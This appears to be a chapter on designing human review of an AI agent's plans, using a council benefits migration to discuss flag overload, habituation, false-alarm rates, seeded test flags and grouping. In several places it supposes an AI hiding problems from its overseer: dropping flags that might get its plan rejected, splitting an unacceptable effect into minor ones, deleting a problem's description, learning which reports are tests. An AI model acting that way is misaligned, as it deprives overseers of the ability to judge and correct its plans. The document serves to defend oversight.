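Suppose the head of benefits can spend 30 minutes on the plan today, but reviewing the flags would take 38. The simplest way for the AI to enforce the limit is to drop eight low-priority flags, which lets the plan start on time but means that approving it settles all eight issues without anyone having considered them. Each of those flags had passed the test for deserving a decision. A cap that works by dropping flags also gives the AI an excuse to leave out whatever might get its plan rejected.

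Something similar happened by accident on one cruise ship. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that officers who wanted some quiet silenced many alarms without formally acknowledging them. If a reading then returned to normal and crossed the limit again, the system did not sound the alarm a second time.

A queue avoids this. The head of benefits handles 30 minutes of flags today and the other eight minutes tomorrow, and the AI doesn't start until then. This works well for an occasional long report, but not when the reviewer is always short of time. If 38 minutes of flags arrived every day, the backlog would grow by eight minutes a day and reach 160 minutes after 20 working days.

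The council could also send the plan back to the AI to be simplified. The AI might write the remedies that its high- and medium-priority flags offer into the plan, such as the 60-day extension for the old supplier's copy, and ask the head of benefits only to approve them. If the high-priority flag then took two minutes and the medium ones one minute each, the report would need

$$(1 \times 2) + (3 \times 1) + (16 \times 1) = 21 \text{ minutes}$$

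This is usually the best response, since it makes the plan safer and quicker to review. It also gives the work to the AI, which has more time than the overseer. The revised report should list the changes, so that the head of benefits can see whether the AI has fixed a problem or only deleted its description.

Some plans are too large to simplify, so the AI has to split them into stages. The council might approve a trial import first and the full move a week later. Splitting doesn't reduce the total work, and may add to it, but the results of the trial could resolve some of the later flags. The council must be able to stop safely after each stage. The first report has to give the expected effects of the whole plan, or the AI could split one unacceptable effect into several that look minor.

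A second reviewer increases the budget. In Turan's model, if the dangerous actions are spread evenly, two reviewers who share the 125 actions would miss about 23% of the dangerous ones, compared with 52% for one reviewer. In practice, both reviewers have to understand the plan. If that takes five minutes each, the total work rises from 38 minutes for the flags alone to 48 minutes, or 24 per person. The reviewers should divide the flags by subject, so that one person sees all the effects on the same households.

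A second reviewer with the right knowledge and authority can be hard to find, though. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that hiring and training add reviewing capacity more slowly than AI can add material to review.

Two recent proposals for controlling AI agents include rules for what happens when reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. If the load exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes restricting what an agent may do, or bringing in a second approver, when there is a flood of approval requests, so that the agent gains nothing by overwhelming its overseer.

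The common principle is that flags beyond what reviewers can handle should delay the plan and never be dropped, which is possible because the AI, unlike an industrial plant, can wait. The council also learns from delays that it has too few reviewers, because people complain about late projects and somebody has to explain the cause. If excess flags are dropped, plans run on time and the shortage stays hidden until something goes wrong.

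Delaying a plan to review more flags can, however, cost more than the review would save. Suppose the last eight flags would take a minute each to review, and each minute would avoid £200 of expected losses, or £1,600 in all. If waiting until tomorrow to review them would cost the council £5,000, the delay would lose money. The head of benefits should then be able to approve the plan with the eight flags still open, as long as the screen lists them and the record shows who made that decision. A colleague can review them while the plan is running. This exception should not apply to high-priority flags, because an irreversible loss may be complete before the colleague reaches the flag.

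If overseers keep making this exception for the same kind of flag, the council should use old reports to test whether that kind belongs in the record instead.

Sometimes the delay is dangerous. The contract with the old supplier is about to end, and if the head of benefits is still reading flags on the last day, 40,000 households may go unpaid. The AI should submit its report early enough for it to wait in a queue and be revised at least once, and should state the latest date for a decision. The council also needs a safe fallback if that date passes without a decision, such as an option to extend the old contract by a month.

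## Why repeated approvals lose attention

An overseer who has enough time may still not pay attention. After fifty reports in which nothing went wrong, the head of benefits could spend the full 38 minutes at the screen and approve the fifty-first without taking it in.

Overload can't be the cause in that case, but habituation may be. Other causes leave the same trace in the council's records, a quick approval, but need different remedies:

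| Cause | Why the overseer approves without thinking | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | There are too many flags for the time available | Fewer flags or more time |
| Habituation | The flag looks like many earlier ones | A different appearance, or time away from flags |
| Tiredness | Long work has worn the overseer out | Rest, or another reviewer |
| Justified distrust | Most earlier flags of this kind were false | More accurate flags, or an easy way to check them |
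| Over-reliance | The overseer assumes the AI has caught any problem | Evidence of how often the AI is wrong |
| Interruption | The flag arrives in the middle of other work | Better timing |

Several of these can affect an overseer at once, and ordinary workplace records rarely separate them. Some experiments do.

### Habituation without overload or tiredness

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues gave people so few warnings that overload could hardly be a factor. On each of 15 weekdays, students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit cards, and had quizzed them on these four. Students who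 accepted too many of the prohibited apps risked losing course credit.

The 102 students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and over a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. One group's warnings always looked the same, and the share of risky apps this group refused fell from 87% at the start to 55% after three weeks. The store kept changing the appearance of the other group's warnings, using 16 designs, half of them animated. That group's refusal rate fell only to 76%.

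At least part of the decline came from seeing the same screen again and again. Five warnings a day are too few to overload anyone, and a short daily task is unlikely to exhaust anyone. Students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, because the researchers had secretly made sure that all the apps were safe. But both groups could learn this equally well, so it doesn't explain why the group with changing warnings refused so many more risky-looking apps.

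The same researchers also scanned the brains of fifteen people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each day, the participants looked at 260 images, mostly security warnings, for three seconds each. Some images were new each day, so the researchers could tell a weaker response to repeated images from a general loss of attention due to tiredness. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell with each repetition of a warning. The average number of points where people's eyes rested fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

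Within a day, each repetition reduced these fixations by about 0.25, so a warning drew about 0.76 fewer at its fourth showing than at its first. A night without warnings restored 0.37, about half of that loss. The scans showed significant recovery after the earlier nights but none by the fifth day.

Habituation also starts early. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that the brain's visual response drops sharply the second time someone sees a warning.

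Tiredness should weaken people's response to everything, while habituation should weaken it only to things that resemble the repeated signal. Vance, Eargle and colleagues used this difference in *The Fog of Warnings*, an online experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, they had to click through a notice reporting their score. Half the participants saw a different message in place of the notice after their first picture, and half saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notices.

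Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck as the new message. Those who had dismissed 14 notices spent about as long on it as those who had dismissed none, so tiredness wasn't making them careless. But people who had dismissed 14 notices were more likely to accept a browser permission request that looked like the score notice. The published odds imply that about 46% of them accepted it, compared with 25% of people who had seen no notices. Acceptance did not rise significantly for two messages that looked quite different from the notice.

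People can therefore habituate to a warning before they first see it. The experiment took about five minutes, so it doesn't show how much tiredness matters over a working day. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports three more experiments, two of them in the field. It concludes that habituation may spread from routine notices to warnings even when people consciously know the difference, and that making warnings look different or changing how people respond to them reduces the effect.

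The council's report has 16 low-priority flags. If the deletion of the old records appears in the same kind of box, with the same Approve button, approving those flags trains the overseer to approve the deletion without paying attention to it.

### Why most warnings of rare dangers are false

People may also stop responding for a good reason, which is that most of the flags really are false. This happens even with an accurate detector if the danger is rare. Let $b$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, $h$ the share of dangerous actions that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. Then

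$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for software that screens a coding agent's actions. The software wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Suppose software with the same error rates sent its flags to a person. For every million actions, the person would receive:

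| Dangerous actions | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

In the last row, someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98% of the time. Even if the software caught every dangerous action, only 2.4% of its flags would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the software would have to cut its false alarms from 0.4% of harmless actions to about 0.008%. Safer agents make the problem worse, because when fewer actions are dangerous, a larger share of the flags is false.

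Most flags in a consequence report mark consequences that someone needs to decide on. The 600 late payments deserve a decision even if the head of benefits accepts them, so approval doesn't make that flag a false alarm. Flags about rare failures, however, are mostly false alarms. If deleting old records has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unacceptable, overseers will check about 999 acceptable deletions for each unacceptable one.

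### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) report four experiments in which 256 participants inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. A detector showed a red light for containers it classified as faulty and a green light for those it classified as sound. It always caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the sound ones.

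The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers between groups. By the formula above, about 10% of the alarms are true if 5% of the containers are faulty, and about 90% are true if 82% are faulty. In other groups, 30%, 50% or 70% of the alarms were true. Everyone practised with the detector and then saw its exact error rates. The penalty for missing a fault was the same as for acting on a false alarm.

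In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, they acted on nearly all of them. When only 10% were true, they acted on about 16% by the second half. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This was sensible, because ignoring every alarm gives the most right answers when most alarms are false and acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one. It also left people more time for their other work.

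In the second experiment, participants could take about eight seconds to check an alarm against reliable data, and almost nobody ignored the alarms. Even when nine in ten were false, people checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were right. Alarms were just as frequent in the first experiment, so repetition can't explain why people ignored them there. People had good reason to distrust those alarms, and being able to check them made alarms worth attending to.

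Raising the time for a check to about 14 seconds changed little. Giving people another task changed more, and the people with the least reliable alarms again ignored most of them. For the late payments, the head of benefits could make an equivalent check by following a link to the rejected bank details and looking at a few. But a link won't help much if the rest of the job leaves no time to open it.

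Participants in the second experiment relied too much on the green lights. When 7% of green lights were wrong, participants checked about 40% of them, but only about 9% when they had another task to do. Even when 28% were wrong, participants with the other task checked only about 30%. The supervisors at Buncefield trusted silent alarms in much the same way.

The participants were students who knew exactly how unreliable the detector was, and they worked in blocks of about 13 minutes. But an overseer has to learn an AI's reliability from experience, over months. Hospitals offer some evidence about that longer period. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from monitors that patients wear. Thirty of the studies reported mainly negative effects, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately disabled alarms.

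### Overridden medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates can exceed 90%. Many overrides are correct, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that doctors have stopped reading the warnings. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-combination alerts in primary care, the researchers judged about two-thirds of 496 overrides defensible. They judged the other 158 (32%) inappropriate, and some of those put patients at risk of seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

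*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists the usual reasons doctors override drug alerts, such as the patient having taken the drug safely before or the doctor planning to monitor the effects. A head of benefits who approves 97% of flags may have equally good reasons. To learn whether an overseer is paying attention, the council has to check whether the approvals were right.

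Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to separate overload from habituation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners, covering nearly 1.3 million reminders, for instance to vaccinate a patient. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no significant difference.

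Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no decline in how often clinicians accepted them, though a decline would be expected if habituation were important. But these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year already. If habituation spreads to new warnings that look like old ones, as it did in the Batman experiment, they may have been paying little attention to the six new reminders from the first day. In that case, a steady but low acceptance rate would be a sign of habituation.

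Other studies have found mixed results on whether clinicians respond less to alerts over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found no significant trend in how often clinicians accepted alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. The acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. Clinicians may have kept accepting these alerts because they were rare, with only 2,361 in all, or because each concerned something specific about the patient, but the study had no comparison group to test either explanation.

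### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of people approving an AI agent's commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

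Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. About 17% stopped it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Software that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them.

The result is limited evidence about real work because it comes from a test environment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if the agent deleted something, and they might have been more careful at their jobs. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The testers' skills are also unclear, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text and developers in a chart caption. Someone who can't read a shell command may approve it even after looking at it carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making software review the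 default.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and the study doesn't show any one person's attention declining. Testers who approve prompts quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, so the late group may have included more careless people from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group.

If the fall is real, it could come from habituation or tiredness, because the testers were getting used to the prompts as they worked longer. They were also learning, reasonably after fifty prompts, that prompts are nearly always harmless. An experiment like the one with the duck could help test whether tiredness is the cause. If testers who had seen 50 ordinary prompts caught a dangerous command in a very different-looking box as often as fresh testers did, tiredness would be an unlikely explanation.

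However, the fall explains little of the overall failure. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, about 874 would still have approved the command, compared with the 910 who did. The testers may have picked up the habit of clicking "yes" from other software before the session began.

The phone-app students did far better, refusing 87% of risky apps at the start and 55% even after three weeks of identical warnings. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the students had advantages that could explain much of the gap. They had a list of four things to refuse and saw a forbidden permission nearly every day, while the testers had to find one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones without a list. The council can't make dangers more common, but it can give its overseers a short list of effects they should never approve without asking someone.

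Permission prompts also interrupt other work. *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings* (Schneier, 2016) describes a Brigham Young University study in which up to 90% of users disregarded warnings that appeared while they were doing something else, such as typing or watching a video. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant explains why they dismiss an alert when opening a patient's chart: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". A consequence report can avoid interrupting people because the AI waits. The head of benefits should open the report at a time set aside for it, and it should never pop up during a meeting.

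Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Any remedy that makes approvals more annoying could push more overseers to do the same.

### Fewer flags and changing appearance

Showing overseers fewer flags has the broadest support of any remedy, although none of the evidence comes from an experiment on overseers. The 30% drop in acceptance per extra reminder comes from comparing clinicians who also had different patients, so removing a reminder might not raise acceptance by the same amount. The stable response to the genetic alerts suggests the benefit can last for years.

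Repeated questions are the obvious ones to remove first. In the records Ancker and colleagues studied, about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts repeated an earlier one about the same patient within a year. If the head of benefits has already decided how the council handles one-day payment delays, the AI can apply that decision to the next plan and note it in the record. It should ask again if the delay gets longer or affects different people.

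Changing a warning's appearance has the best experimental evidence as a way to keep people's attention. After three weeks, students with changing warnings refused 76% of risky apps, 21 percentage points more than students whose warnings stayed the same. Their refusal rate had still fallen by 11 points, and the experiment ended then, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last a year. Vance and colleagues also had to supply four new designs every four days.

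Position and colour show the overseer how important a flag in a consequence report is, and constant redesign makes those cues harder to read. It is better to keep low-priority flags uniform and reserve a different look and way of responding for high-priority ones. For example, the head of benefits could approve low-priority flags with a button but have to choose between two written options for the deletion.

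### Typed reasons and second signatures

Many medication systems require staff to enter a reason when they override an alert, in the hope that this will make them think first. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which staff overrode 97% of drug-allergy alerts despite having to enter a reason.

Staff who override alerts often give no useful reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals chose "physician approved override" from a menu for 43% of overridden alerts and gave no reason for 38%. They typed their own reason 13,461 times, and 68% of these entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

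Neither study compares the same alerts with and without a required reason, so the requirement may have had some effect. But it doesn't guarantee that people think about the alert. A question that nobody can answer without reading the flag might work better, such as "What is the last day the council can extend the old supplier's copy?" The council would have to test this and use it only for high-priority flags, because answering sixteen such questions in every report would soon become routine too.

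Stronger barriers are associated with much higher compliance. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the barriers may not explain all of the difference. A high interception rate also doesn't mean that doctors read the alerts, since a barrier can work without their attention.

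Abu Esba and colleagues describe a rule that their Saudi healthcare system introduced after a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed the same allergy alert and the patient was harmed. If a patient has had a severe reaction to a drug, a second prescriber must now sign before the order can go ahead. The rule took effect in 2023, and the 2024 paper describes plans for two years of monitoring but has no results yet. Adding another person may not prevent such accidents, because three people had already had a chance to stop the drug in the original case. If the council requires a second signature, the second person should judge the flag without seeing the first person's answer.

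### Breaks and rotation

A night away from warnings restored about half of the eye movements lost during the day. In the phone-app experiment, the odds that a student refused a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a day or more without warnings. But people start to habituate again with the next warning, and refusals still fell over the three weeks despite nights and weekends off.

The council can use the effect by putting the high-priority flag first in the day's review, when the head of benefits has had a night's rest. Rotating the review between two managers in alternate weeks might add to the effect, since each would see half as many flags and have a week to recover. However, these experiments didn't test rotation, and it requires training two people, neither of whom would see every plan. Rotation also doesn't address justified distrust, because even a rested overseer has little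 reason to read flags when they know that 98% of them are false.

### Seeded flags

A seeded flag is a test item with a known right answer, hidden among the real flags. For example, if the head of benefits approves a seeded flag proposing to delete the only copy of the payment records, the council learns that nobody was reading it. Anthropic's planted command was effectively a seeded flag. It measured attention across a large group very well but gave almost no information about any individual, because each person had only one chance to catch it.

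Measuring one overseer's catch rate takes many tests. If the head of benefits gets one seeded flag in each of 20 reports and catches 16, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the council still couldn't distinguish an excellent overseer from a mediocre one.

Each test also uses some of the attention it measures. If a seeded flag takes four minutes to review, as a medium-priority flag does, a 38-minute report takes 11% longer to review. When the reviewer's time for the day is fixed, that leaves four fewer minutes for real flags.

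Tests can also make overseers less likely to report a real danger. Suppose one real flag in 1,000 describes something the overseer ought to stop, and one flag in 20 is a test. Then about 98% of the flags that ought to be stopped are tests. An overseer who sees a shocking flag will probably think "this must be the test", and may reject it without telling anyone that something is seriously wrong. The overseer therefore has to respond to a test in the same way as to a real danger, and the council should reveal the test only after that response is complete.

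The best argument for seeded flags is that, on the same figures, they raise the share of flags that reward careful reading from 0.1% to about 5%. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people who couldn't check an alarm responded more when more of the alarms were true, so seeded flags might add more attention than they take up. But the lowest share in those experiments was 10%, and the alarms were real within the simulation.

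The council could test whether seeded flags are worth the time they take by giving frequent ones to only some of its overseers, then giving all overseers the same few tests. The flags are worth the time if the first group catches more of these shared tests without missing more of the real problems that come to light later.

Until then, a low rate of seeded flags is safer. One seeded flag in every fifth report adds about 2% to the review time. If ten overseers each handle 50 reports a year, this rate produces 100 tests a year, enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about eight percentage points if it is near 80%. Software outside the AI's control should choose and insert the seeded flags, so that the AI cannot learn which reports will contain a test.

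## How to group and summarise flags

The head of benefits has 30 minutes for a report that takes 38, and low-priority flags take up 16 of those minutes. Many of these flags raise almost the same question. If the AI groups them, the head of benefits can answer that question once instead of five or six times. Grouping is safer than a cap that drops some flags, because every flag stays in the report, but a bad heading can hide a serious flag among harmless ones.

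### Four ways to group flags

An AI can group flags by common cause, by the decision they call for, by the people affected or by priority. In the council's plan, with some further invented details, the four would look like this:

| Group by | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | What could the council fix to prevent several effects at once? | The new system rejects some bank details, which delays 600 payments and forces the council to make emergency payments |
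| Decision | What does the head of benefits have to decide? | Six services will close during the switch weekend, and choosing another weekend would move all six closures |
| People affected | Who bears the effects, and does anyone bear several? | 250 households will get a late payment and also have to confirm their address in writing |
| Priority | What should the head of benefits read first? | The deletion of the old records comes before the closures |

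Arranging the report to make one of these questions easy to answer usually makes another harder. If the AI sorts everything by decision, the late payments and the address letters end up in different places, and nobody notices that 250 households get both. If it sorts by people affected, the choice of weekend appears under several headings.

One report can still answer all four questions. The AI should order the flags by priority and group the low-priority ones by decision, because only this grouping directly reduces the number of decisions the overseer must make. It should put the common cause inside a flag, where it suggests a remedy, and list the people affected in a summary at the top.

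Some evidence supports grouping. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes tests of how quickly and accurately 15 licensed operators could get information from alarm displays. Grouping the alarms by system and function helped. In the Louisiana State University experiments, grouping by priority clearly helped the students at the highest alarm rate but helped the professionals less.

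However, no arrangement suits everyone. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports a trial in which a display's value depended partly on how the operator worked through the alarms. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants operators to be able to regroup alarms by time, system, area, priority or the operator responsible. The council could give the head of benefits one standard page and let them re-sort it in similar ways.

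### How control rooms group alarms

When a compressor stops, pressures and flows around it leave their normal range, and each can set off an alarm. A first-cause display, which engineers call "first-out", shows the alarm that triggered the shutdown and suppresses those that follow from it. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends this, except for key alarms that operators must always see.

Often the known event is simpler. Power Magazine gives the example of a vessel with one alarm for a high level and another for a very high level. Liquid that has reached the very high level must have passed the high one, so the first alarm adds no information. Similarly, an alarm for low flow through a pump is useless while the pump is switched off.

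Engineers can also replace several alarms with one that describes the state of a whole system, such as "loss of cooling". The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends this only if the new alarm removes many simpler ones or points more directly to the cause. By the same standard, "Payments disrupted" would be a poor heading for the council's 600 late payments, because it is vaguer than the flag it replaces.

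State-based alarms depend on what the plant is doing. Low pressure may be a fault in a running reactor but normal during start-up, so the system raises the alarm only when the reactor is running. Similarly, the US aviation regulator's guidance *AC 25.1322-1* (FAA, 2010) says that cockpit alerting systems must hold back alerts that are inappropriate or unnecessary in a particular phase of flight. Designers may also combine several alerts about consequences into one higher-level alert.

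The FAA says manufacturers that leave out alerts should show by analysis and tests that doing so does not harm safety. It also says pilots should be able to call back a message they clear while the problem persists, and that they need some way to know that there are messages out of view. A consequence report should likewise show the overseer how many entries are hidden.

For the council, the operating state is the stage of the plan. The old and new systems will naturally show different totals while the AI is still copying records, but the same difference after the switch could mean that the council is underpaying people. A flag about the difference should therefore give the stage at which it stops being normal.

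An expected event that doesn't happen can also be a warning, and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate suggests setting alarms for such cases. Suppose the AI forecasts that the new system will reject the bank details of 600 households, but the system rejects none. It may have handled the format correctly, or it may not be checking bank details at all.

Suppression applies only partly to plans. An operator can ignore the low-flow alarm because the pump has already stopped, but the head of benefits is still deciding whether to let the cause happen and needs to weigh its effects. Everything in a consequence report follows from the plan, so an AI that suppressed all the effects of a known event would have nothing to report. It should use the cause as a heading and list the effects beneath it.

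### The ethylene-plant study

Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a test of a much larger cut in alarms than most plants attempt. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, averaging about seven years' experience, each worked through four emergencies on a detailed simulator. In every emergency a refrigeration compressor stopped, and the operator had to isolate the plant while it burned off excess gas in the flare. The operator also had to discover that one valve they had closed was still open, although the display showed it as closed.

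The researchers varied the alarm setup and the amount of automation. An emergency set off about 250 alarms if the alarms had not been reviewed, and about five if they were state-based. A program called "safe park" could carry out most of the shutdown by itself, which cut the operator's own actions from about 120 to about eight. Each operator worked through all four combinations in random order, with a different faulty valve each time.

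After each emergency, the operators rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The simulator recorded how much gas the plant flared from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve.

| Change | Perceived workload | Gas flared |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 alarms cut to about five | Fell | About the same |
| About 120 actions cut to about eight | Fell | Fell |

Removing 98% of the alarms made the work feel easier, but the study gives no evidence that it improved the outcome. If the shorter alarm list had helped operators find the valve much sooner, they would probably also have flared less gas.

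The article's general conclusion goes further, attributing improved system performance to both alarm rationalization and automation. It gives reductions of 35–70% in response time, workload and flaring, without separating the effects of the two changes. The flaring result supports the conclusion only for automation, and response time isn't among the measures the article describes.

The journal version of the study, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), includes a third, intermediate level of alarm reduction. In the abstract, the researchers also report that both changes affected workload and performance. But the statistical test named there examines the two outcomes jointly, so a strong effect on workload alone could make the result significant. In one of the paper's published highlights, they credit both techniques with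 better performance, but in another, on state-based alarms alone, they mention only lower workload.

The shorter list may still have advantages that this test could not show. Eleven operators are too few to rule out a modest effect on flaring. The researchers had told them that a valve would fail, so they were looking for the fault regardless of the alarms. They had also known the automation for years, but the display with five alarms was new to them.

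For the council, the result favours having the AI write remedies into the plan over just tidying the list of problems. A better heading would make the late payments easier to read about, but if the AI converts the 600 sets of bank details before the switch, those households get their money on time.

### Whether apparently redundant alarms are useful

Stanton and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that alarm reduction had helped less than its designers expected. Their examples include Sanquist and Fujita's experiment, described earlier, in which operators with fewer alarms were slower to control the plant, and a study by Baker and colleagues, who could not show that removing alarms by logical rules improved performance.

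Both studies have weaknesses. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Baker's team changed the type of display along with the number of alarms, so nobody can separate the two effects. Their system also hid the removed alarms completely. In a paper from a year before the one Stanton cites, Fujita and Sanquist followed only three operators and had trouble drawing conclusions from what the operators said as they worked.

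The commission's review also includes more favourable results. In other tests by Fujita, nine crews using a system that sorted alarms by importance noticed a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios. In a separate study, suppressing the alarms that normally accompany a shutdown halved the number of unusual alarms that operators missed. The review draws no clear conclusion from all these results.

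The main argument against suppression is that an alarm can be useful even when an operator could have predicted it. If a pump stops and low flow and low pressure follow, the later alarms confirm that the first wasn't caused by a faulty sensor, and their order shows how the disturbance is spreading. Stanton and colleagues argue that operators who lose this information have to monitor and search more to do equally well. In the study of shutdown alarms, one operator objected to the suppression because the timing of the normal alarms helped the crew understand what was happening.

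This argument is weaker for consequence reports. Separate instruments measure flow and pressure, so each reading is a partial check on the other. The forecasts in a report all come from the same AI. If it has misread the supplier's contract, ten effects that follow from the misreading will agree with each other. Extra entries may still expose a contradiction or give the overseer a fuller picture, but having more of them is not a reason to trust them.

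The usual reply to the argument is that operators can request the details. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested this with six two-person crews from a Finnish nuclear power station. Each crew handled 16 disturbances in a simulator in Norway. Removing alarms irrelevant to the situation cut the total by about half, and also removing redundant ones brought the reduction to about three-quarters.

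Performance hardly changed. The researchers think the alarm displays were good enough at every level of reduction, and that operators turned to other screens when one became crowded. But ten of the 12 operators ranked the largest reduction first, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. Ten also preferred calling up suppressed alarms to having a second list permanently in view. The operators identified no important information that the reduction had removed.

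But many of these operators stopped scrolling through the alarm lists when they were busy. Details on request therefore help only an overseer who has time to ask for them. Since the council has just 16 short flags, it can print every one beneath its heading, on the same screen, and put only the longer explanations behind a link.

All these experiments took place in simulators or on test displays. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that researchers still lack evaluations of tools such as alarm systems during actual operations. The council would have to find out for itself whether grouping works over months of real plans.

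### From sixteen flags to three groups

The council's 16 low-priority flags fall into three groups, each with one main decision:

- Six services, including the benefits website, will close for up to four hours during the switch weekend. The head of benefits can accept the weekend or choose another.
- Five letters will have new wording or dates, including one that asks 900 households to confirm their address. The head of benefits can approve them or ask for changes.
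- Five small costs, such as overtime and postage, come to £9,000. The head of benefits can approve the spending or set a lower limit.

If each group takes two minutes, the report needs

$$(1 \times 10) + (3 \times 4) + (3 \times 2) = 28 \text{ minutes}$$

It now has seven items instead of 20. With the same allowance for reviews that run long, the head of benefits should set aside about 36 minutes instead of 46.

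In two minutes, the head of benefits can spend a minute on the shared decision and about ten seconds on each of the six lines. This is reasonable only because the lines depend on the same decision. If the head of benefits had to weigh each closure separately, the review would still take six minutes, even with the lines grouped under one heading.

The drop from 20 items to seven doesn't show that the report has improved, either. Similarly, Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) say in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* that software that counts alarms often reveals little about whether an operator can respond to a particular one. The council could take an old plan with a known problem, give some managers a grouped report on it and others an ungrouped one, and compare how many in each group find the problem.

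### What a heading can hide

Suppose one of the five letters tells 12 households that the council has reduced their benefit, and the switch would delay that letter until after the appeal deadline. The heading "Five letters will have new wording or dates" would be accurate, but the changes to the other four letters are harmless, and a reader in a hurry would assume the same of the fifth. If the head of benefits approved the group, the 12 households would lose their chance to appeal.

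The risk grows with the size of the group. If each of six flags has a 2% chance of being unacceptable, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one is unacceptable is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 11\%$$

An irreversible loss should therefore never go into a group, even if it is far too small for the reserved place at the top of the report. Giving it a separate flag takes little extra time, about a minute instead of ten seconds. Posting any letter is technically irreversible, so the rule should cover only losses of something people would want back, such as a record or a legal right.

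The head of benefits must also be able to approve part of a group. If a single button covered all five letters, stopping the bad one would mean stopping the other four, and an overseer under pressure might approve all five instead. Each line needs its own option to approve or reject, with a button for the whole group only as a shortcut. If rejecting one line would affect other parts of the plan, the AI has to say so.

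Averages can make a serious harm look trivial. If 600 of the 40,000 households wait three days for their money, the average delay is

$$\frac{600 \times 3}{40{,}000} = 0.045 \text{ days}$$

or about 65 minutes. "Payments will arrive about an hour late on average" is true, but no household waits an hour. Most wait no time at all, and 600 may have no money for food or rent. A heading should state how many people are affected and the worst effect on any of them.

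Small effects add up within a group, so the AI should rank a group by its total. Fifty costs of £1,800 each come to £90,000, which might deserve medium priority.

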